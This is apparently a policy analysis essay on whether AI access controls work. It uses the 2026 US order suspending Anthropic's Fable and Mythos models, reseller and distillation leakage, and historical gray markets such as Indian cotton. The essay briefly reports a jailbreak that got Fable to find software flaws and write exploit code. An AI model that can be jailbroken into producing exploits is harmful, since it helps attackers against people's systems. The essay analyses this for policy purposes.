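Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon quotes, says the June 2026 order was the first in which a government made a developer restrict a particular model by nationality. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, even one living in the United States, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

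Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first writing a rule for the whole industry. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering goods that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

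The order stretched the export rules in two ways. It applied to every foreigner in the world, Canadians included, although the regulation concerns particular countries. It also required the department to treat sending an answer over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had skipped legally required steps and whether other models had the same capability. No court answered the legal question. The customer, a legal-technology start-up called Legion, dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls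 in Law360* (2026).

The order was extremely effective at stopping use. Anthropic's customers had accounts rather than copies of the model, so the company could cut all of them off without having to find them. The shutdown must have reached the transfer stations too, because their accounts use the same servers as everyone else's. No other control on access to Claude has had that effect on resellers.

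But Anthropic could block foreigners only by blocking Americans too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objects to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. Because the models were off for everyone, the order tested only whether a developer can turn off its own product. It would have tested whether a gray market could get around it if Anthropic had left the models on for Americans, since resellers with American accounts would then have had access to sell.

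The chokepoint lasts only while the developer controls every copy of the weights. It also depends on the company obeying, as Anthropic did while publicly disagreeing.

### Whether users went elsewhere

The best data on switching come from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on its traffic, concludes that the Chinese company Z.ai took customers from Anthropic. Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's launch to 17.6% in the last full week of June. The share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%.

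The shift looks less dramatic in the post's own numbers. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before the launch, so about half of the later fall only reversed the gain from launch week. Its traffic in late June was still more than a fifth higher than before Fable came out, because OpenRouter as a whole had grown. The combined share of the five Chinese developers in the data fell from 66.8% to 65.8%, so GLM may have taken most of its new traffic from other Chinese models. GLM's older model already had nearly 2% of traffic in early June, based on the daily figures.

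The timing also points to the new model rather than the ban. Fable was unavailable for three days before GLM-5.2 reached OpenRouter on 16 June. Developers could have switched to GLM-5.1 during those days, but its traffic was below normal. Two of the days were a weekend, when use usually drops, but traffic was still about a fifth lower than usual on the Monday.

Some experts told Reuters that the order and the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had fuelled demand for GLM-5.2 (Chen and Soni, 2026). The analyst Poe Zhao expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would move only some of their work to the Chinese model. The traffic fits that prediction better than it fits a mass departure. Developers on OpenRouter can change models easily, so any rush should have appeared there first. A large company may take months to change its systems, and 18 days is too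 short to show whether the order led it to start.

Most people who lost access to Fable could also use another Claude model, because the order didn't restrict the others. Anthropic's programming tool ran mainly on those other models. Even in July, when Fable was available again, companies in one set of card-payment data spent far more on Opus 4.8 than on Fable. Willison (2026) thinks Fable's high price made it less popular.

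There seem to be no published figures on resellers for those weeks. Resellers could not have supplied genuine Fable without a stolen copy or an exception to the shutdown, so anyone selling it under that name was almost certainly selling something else. Their sales of other models may have risen, but those models were still available from Anthropic, so there is no obvious reason to expect that.

### What the ban cost

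The direct financial damage appears small. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts made before and after the order. The median forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The estimated chance that the company would go public before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, but it priced its shares on 18 November 2026.

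Forecasts can't measure a loss, but Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the order, rising 45% in the third quarter to $16.8 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown from earlier growth mostly to stronger competition and to worries about how long Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data. The company had introduced 30-day retention to study jailbreaks, so its safeguards, rather than the order, may account for some of the lost business.

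Individual customers were less well protected. Legion claimed that every day without Fable disrupted its product, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. Foreign institutions that had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software also lost access, and when the government partly relented on 26 June, it restored access only for a set of American organisations. Anthropic's fix, a new classifier, also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

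Damage to trust is the hardest harm to estimate and could be the largest. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that denying access drives users to open models, most of them Chinese, and treats the release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the order. Z.ai's marketing certainly was a response, but a model of that size takes more than a few days to build, so the release must have been well under way. Gordon also found that the four most-used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese in the week of the order. Many foreign customers were already using Chinese models because they were cheap, and the shutdown gave them another good reason to do so.

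### Why the order ended

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. His stated reason was that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI agreed the safeguards were strong. By this account, the government found a danger and lifted the ban once the company had dealt with it.

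A second explanation is that there was never much danger. Researchers at Amazon developed the jailbreak and used it to get Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic wanted this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it, and the government has published nothing to contradict it.

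Politics offers a third explanation. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting since February, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as more punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its own model as dangerous. By late June both sides had reasons to stop fighting. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the company's share sale. The administration was running a programme to promote American AI abroad, and Dean Ball, one of its former advisers, told Axios that the order had made that strategy irrelevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*,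 2026). David Sacks, until recently the president's AI adviser, was warning against slowing American companies while GLM-5.2 caught up.

These explanations are hard to separate because the new classifier, the commitments and the easing of political tensions all came at the same time. Punishment alone seems unlikely, since the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in the same month, which shows that its worry about hacking ability went beyond one company. OpenAI agreed, whereas Anthropic had reportedly refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which may be why only Anthropic received an order. The jailbreak alone is also a poor explanation if older and weaker models could do the same thing.

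Most plausibly, officials had a real but badly specified concern and the order gave them a strong bargaining position. Besides a fix for one jailbreak, they obtained Anthropic's promise of early access to future models, technical staff to help government testers, and computing power for joint research. An executive order of 2 June had made such cooperation voluntary. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, and Spencer Fane's lawyers note that he set no criteria for doing so. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic still listed the risk of similar actions in its share prospectus months later.

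### When the seller can move

Spyware companies, which sell software for secretly monitoring phones and computers, can relocate more easily than Anthropic, which could hardly have moved abroad over a weekend. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which members coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Some countries never joined, and some members enforced the rules loosely. The Atlantic Council mapped the industry from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid restrictions in any one country. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers when it faced Israeli export controls. Founders and staff often reappear at new companies after the old ones attract attention.

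The finding covers where vendors moved, not how much spyware they sold afterwards. Moving takes time and money, so the controls may have reduced or delayed sales even though vendors got around them. A leading AI developer also has much more to move than a spyware firm. Its data centres, chips and cloud contracts are expensive and easy to find, and the United States controls exports of the chips it would need to start again elsewhere.

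In AI, the companies that use subsidiaries are mostly buyers. The Atlantic Council reports that the Financial Times found OpenAI and Google had supplied services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the list restricts only the Pentagon's own purchasing, so the arrangement was legal. The Council wants sellers to establish who owns each customer and reseller, and wants officials to track individuals as well as company names. Those checks would make subsidiaries less useful for hiding who the buyer is. They would not affect developers outside American control, so the Council also wants allies to adopt the restrictions. China, where the strongest open-weight models come from, is unlikely to join them.

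## How far past cases can forecast AI leakage

Past gray markets can help forecast AI leakage only where AI shares the features that made a product leak or kept it from leaking. Indian cotton is the most useful comparison because the breeding plants, the hybrid seed and the seed saved from the hybrid crop leaked in different ways, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

### From cotton seed to AI models

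| Cotton | AI | What matches | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent lines | Model weights | The holder can keep making the full-quality product | Parent lines need land, workers and a season; a file copies in minutes but needs chips to run |
| F1 seed | Paid access | The customer gets full quality without the means to make more | Nobody can take back a packet of seed; a developer can refuse the next request |
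| F2 seed | Distilled model | It comes from the product, and is weaker, cheaper and still useful | F2 seed gets worse with each generation; a developer can improve a distilled model and copy it perfectly |

This is only an analogy. It suggests what to look for in AI, but it isn't evidence that AI will behave like cotton.

In the first row, which has the clearest lesson, Gujarat had its best chance to stop the illegal hybrid while one company and its contractors held most of the parent lines. An AI developer that still holds every copy of its model's weights is in a similar position.

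The third row's comparison fails in a more important way. Farmers who planted illegal F2 seed got about a third less cotton than from illegal F1 seed, but paid less than half the price. A company that distils a model similarly accepts a weaker product for less money. But F2 seed loses quality without fresh F1 seed, whereas a distilled model has its own weights. Its developer can keep copying and improving it after losing all access to the original, much as a breeder can with a parent line.

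Kimi K3 may be an example. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that on 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot published the weights five days later, and suspending accounts could not affect them after that. The dates suggest that Fable's role was limited, though. Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3, so any distillation probably came late in K3's training.

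### Restrictions that nobody remembers

Smuggled soybeans and PGP are well known because people got hold of them. A restriction that people mostly obey leaves little to write about, so famous cases will make restrictions seem to fail more often than they do.

Suppose governments restrict 100 technologies, and a large gray market develops for 30 of them. If historians write about 80% of those 30 but only 10% of the other 70, their books will cover 24 failures and 7 successes. Readers would conclude that restrictions fail 77% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. These numbers are invented, but a weaker bias could also mislead readers.

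In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas makes a similar point about technologies that nobody built. States gave up radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered, and few people remember that they did. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though many still need proper analysis.

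AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three cases more closely. Geoengineering might prevent $1–10 trillion a year in damage from global warming for $1–10 billion a year, yet nobody has deployed it. Several countries have refused or obstructed nuclear power at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. Drug companies didn't deliberately infect volunteers to test the first covid vaccines, though doing so might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner.

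These cases show that a very large benefit to society does not always tempt somebody to break the rules. But they are weak evidence about gray markets, because a private buyer couldn't purchase any of the three and use it quietly at home. AI Impacts' own biggest reason for doubt is the uncertainty about who would have captured the value.

A fairer test would use something that individuals want for themselves. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, a survey of attempts to restrain technology, includes two candidates. The first is human reproductive cloning, where bans have held, apparently because hardly anybody wants it. The second is online gambling. In 2006 the United States barred its banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some gamblers got around the law, but it kept a market aimed at Americans from growing.

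Online gambling resembles access to a closed model, since both are online services that customers pay for repeatedly. But Claude resellers in China take payment through WeChat and Alipay, which American regulators don't control, and peptide vendors turned to cryptocurrency when banks refused their business. So the gambling case supports payment controls only where the government has power over the companies that handle the money.

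Even with a complete list of cases, the successes would be hard to count. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, and genetically modified crops in some countries, as plausible cases of restraint that the project has not investigated. Both also had large illegal trades. Most of the world stopped using CFCs, but smugglers sold thousands of tonnes of them, so the ban could be counted as either a success or a failure.

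Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body sets and enforces the ban. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight and have strong reasons to want it. None of the bans in the survey was completely effective. By these criteria, leading AI chips should be much easier to control than model weights, but strong demand makes both harder to control. Maas adds that AI lacks several features that helped past restraint, such as a long development path with no profitable products along the way.

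Selection bias is therefore a good reason to distrust any claim that restricted technologies usually leak. It gives less reason for optimism about AI, because the successful restrictions that have been forgotten mostly covered things that few people wanted or that nobody could use in private.

### When a few users are enough

Illegal Bt cotton did little known harm, and Indian regulators approved the same gene in other hybrids in 2002, the year after officials found the illegal crop. Any harm from an unapproved seed should be roughly proportional to the area planted, so a control that removes 90% of the crop should remove about 90% of the harm. For some AI capabilities, though, a few users might be enough to cause a disaster.

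If 1,000 people each used a model to attempt a catastrophic attack with a 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. A control that stopped 90% of them, which would be an excellent result in seed inspection, would still leave 100 attempts and a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The control would have to stop 99% to lower that chance to about 10%.

This is a reason both to tighten controls and not to rely on them. Toner accepts that a single attack could be catastrophic and that nobody can currently prevent one reliably. But a government trying to keep a capability scarce as it gets cheaper would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium each year, until the government had to scrutinize anyone with a large plot of land because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

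An attacker who gets past the controls on a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to use a biological weapon, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They would focus defensive effort on those later steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the example above, where the control stops 90% of attackers, halving the chance of success for each of the rest lowers the overall risk from 63% to 39%. These defences also work against people who never needed the restricted model.

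The practical skill may be a weaker barrier than it was. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Restrictions on closed models were evidently not keeping this knowledge scarce, though a test score doesn't show that a novice could make a pathogen.

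*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reported in February that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence is some evidence of safety, since such misuse would probably have appeared if capable attackers were common. But it is weak evidence about rare disasters, and models as capable as today's have not been freely available for long.

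### How much a delay is worth

AI models improve so quickly that an old copy soon falls far behind, whereas seed that worked in 2001 still killed bollworms in 2003. Farmers had no reason to expect seed several times better within the year.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model *L* months behind should therefore have a horizon shorter by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/3.6. For a lag of eight months, the longest of the recent estimates for open-weight models, the factor is about 4.7.

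The table applies this to a leading model with a 27-hour horizon, the longest that METR reports for a public model.

| Months behind | Horizon shorter by a factor of | Horizon of the older model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 8 | 4.7 | 5.8 hours |
| 12 | 10 | 2.7 hours |

The first row is close to the newest general estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December. The last row describes a hypothetical thief who steals today's best model and is still using it unchanged a year later.

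The factor of 4.7 is more reliable than the estimates in hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that plausible changes in method moved the doubling time by less than 10%, which would put the factor between about 4.1 and 5.5. A systematic error in estimating how long the tasks take people could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would shift the old and new models' horizons together, leaving the ratio between them about the same.

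The bigger uncertainty is whether these horizons apply to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. It also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon has grown much more slowly than the trend. Models are also weaker on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If horizons in real work doubled every seven months, an eight-month lag would mean only about a 2.2-fold difference in horizon length.

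The calculation also leaves out that an old model stays as dangerous as it was. If a skilled person needs four hours to break into a hospital's network, both the 27-hour model and the 5.8-hour model could do it. The lag protects the hospital only from attacks that need the newer model.

An old model may become more dangerous over time because its users can train it further. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would judge published weights by what a well-resourced group could get out of them, rather than by how the model performs on release. Running an old model can also be cheap. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that, at advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack would cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But an old model's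 attack may fail if the target, such as a hospital, has repaired its network in the meantime.

So the value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Commey models a developer that gives selected defenders early access before releasing a model to everyone. The head start is useful only if a defender has protection in place before the public release and before an attacker finds a substitute. If defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of *λ* a year, and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability of a useful head start is

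*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

An eight-month window would help a fast defender much more than a slow one. If an attacker needs about a year on average (*λ* = 0.95, one of Commey's illustrative values), a defender who needs about five months on average (*μ* = 2.5) has a 65% chance of finishing in time. A defender who needs two years, as a small hospital might, has only a 21% chance.

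### Why people disagree about a few months

One serious argument that controls are futile is that denying people a technology speeds up the search for a substitute. Stout cites a study of the "China Rule", a set of American export controls from 2007. The controls reduced imports of the targeted goods at first, but affected Chinese companies and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Graylin and Rosenwasser think something similar happened in AI, where China narrowed the gap during three years of chip restrictions. That fits their argument, though nobody knows how much faster the gap would have narrowed without the restrictions.

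The sceptics also worry that controls would be burdensome and fragile. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a government serious about keeping capabilities scarce to go beyond chip controls and require licences for models, limit open weights and perhaps restrict where researchers can work. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, these controls could all fail at once, and a society that had relied on them would be badly prepared.

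Controls can be worthwhile even if they don't last. Toner thinks that even the current practice of keeping new models private, with open equivalents following months or years later, is valuable. The delay gives hospitals and power companies time to fix old software, plan for emergencies and stockpile protective equipment. They couldn't prepare as well before a new capability appeared, because they wouldn't know what to prepare for. Some controls also have few drawbacks. A developer that releases a dangerous capability three months late loses some sales but doesn't put anyone under surveillance.

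The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Stout concedes that export controls can delay the spread of AI, and Toner agrees that trying to stop it permanently would be invasive and ineffective. They disagree about whether anyone will use the extra time well, and there is little evidence on that. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes AI-discovered software flaws to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly the flaws get fixed. Such figures would help settle the disagreement more than another smuggling case would.

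### Users with more than one route

Most buyers in the older gray markets were farmers, drivers or patients, who bought whatever the local dealer had. But an intelligence agency or a large AI company can try several routes at once. Kratsios's allegation against Moonshot, for example, involved both distillation and restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

In Commey's model, if someone has several independent routes to a capability, the rates add up. With three routes that would each take three years on average, the expected wait is one year. Closing one route completely lengthens the wait to a year and a half, and closing two lengthens it to three years, so each closure adds more delay than the one before. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) follows roughly this reasoning. It predicts that people will get around any single control and recommends combining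 limits on computing power with checks on who uses models and how. The model's estimates of delay are optimistic, because a company that loses one route will presumably put more effort into the others.

Withholding a model can also give sophisticated attackers an advantage, Commey shows, if they find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. But a downloadable model doesn't necessarily help a small defender. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, far more than most hospitals could run.

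Commey compared four policies, from keeping a model closed to publishing it with almost no safeguards, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy was best under some combinations. Keeping the model closed was best in 18% of them, but that share ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely the assumptions could vary. A theoretical model with inputs this uncertain can't show which camp is right.

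Some differences between these users and farmers make the controls easier to enforce. Brazil and India held back partly because enforcement would have hurt large numbers of their own voters, but no American politician depends on the votes of Chinese AI developers. A large company also has foreign assets and customers that a government can threaten. The political obstacle in AI is more likely to be a domestic industry that profits from sales, as Gujarat's seed producers did. None of the older cases helps much in predicting what intelligence agencies will do, because they don't need to make a profit.

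### Forecasts for weights, access and chips

**Weights.** If Chinese developers keep publishing their strongest models, anyone with enough computing power will be able to run a model as capable as a closed one within about a year of the closed model's public release, even if nobody steals it. This forecast is wrong if open-weight models stay more than twelve months behind closed ones throughout 2027, on tests that developers can't train for. It depends on decisions by a few companies and the Chinese government, which could stop publication. If a closed developer gives its weights to hundreds of outside organisations to run themselves, a copy will probably become public within a year. LLaMA leaked much faster than that. Two years without a leak would be strong evidence against this second forecast. A forecast about secret theft by states would not be useful, because the public might never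 see the evidence that refuted it.

**Access.** As long as a developer sells a model to the public in most countries but excludes others, resellers will keep offering it to individuals in the excluded countries, usually below the official price. This forecast would be wrong if genuine access through Chinese transfer stations cost more than the official price for six months, since that would mean accounts had become scarce. If only vetted organisations can use a model, occasional leaks lasting days or weeks are more likely, because the developer can cut off intruders once it notices them. This second forecast would be wrong if shops openly sold real access to such a model for more than three months. These are the firmest forecasts because they mostly extend what resellers and developers already do.

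**Chips.** If the United States enforces its November 2026 rule on rented chips and manufacturers keep refusing suspicious orders, smuggling will continue, but smuggled chips will become noticeably more expensive relative to legal ones. They probably sold for between 1 and 1.5 times the legal price in 2024, and should sell for more than 1.5 times by the end of 2027. A lower ratio would not by itself refute the forecast, because good Chinese chips could also hold the price down. But if the ratio stayed below 1.5 while customs records showed more than the $11 billion of suspicious trade counted for 2026, smugglers would evidently be expanding with little difficulty, and the futility view would be right about chips. If enforcement lapses instead, the quantity smuggled should rise with little change in price.
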